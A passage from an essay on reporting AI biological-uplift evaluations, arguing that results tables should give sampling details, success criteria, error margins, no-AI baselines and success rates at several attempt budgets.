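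A real table would need more than these five columns. Each row should state how many samples the evaluators drew, how they chose the final answer, and whether they counted a refusal or a timeout as a failure. It should also state what they counted as success, because a high mark for a plan, a plan without a fatal mistake and a working result at the bench are different achievements. Each number should have a margin of error and a note of whether anyone measured it in a laboratory. The table should also include the corresponding rates without AI, because the success rate with AI doesn't by itself show how much the model contributed.

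One objection is that nobody knows the right attempt budgets. Nobody counted Aum's laboratory attempts, and the published figures from the Active Site trial give the number of attempts only for the people who succeeded. A developer could write "three attempts" into a threat model only because three gives an acceptable answer. The table would then look more precise than a single-attempt rate but would be based on a guess.

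Fixing the budget before the test keeps developers from picking a convenient number afterwards, but the number may still be wrong. It is more useful to publish the success rate for several budgets, perhaps one, three and ten attempts, so that readers who disagree with the developer's assumption can use their own. In the example, anyone who thinks a novice could make three attempts would see that Model A is the greater concern.

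Evaluators can easily produce results for several budgets when the attempts are samples on a computer, because they already have the separate runs. This is much harder for bench attempts, because people carry out correct protocols badly, learn from some failures and misread others, and sometimes have to stop. The percentages in the table don't account for any of this. A developer could multiply them by an estimate of how often a novice carries out a correct protocol successfully, but that estimate would have to come from laboratory trials. An estimate that suits cell culture would be far too high for molecular cloning, where far fewer novices succeeded.
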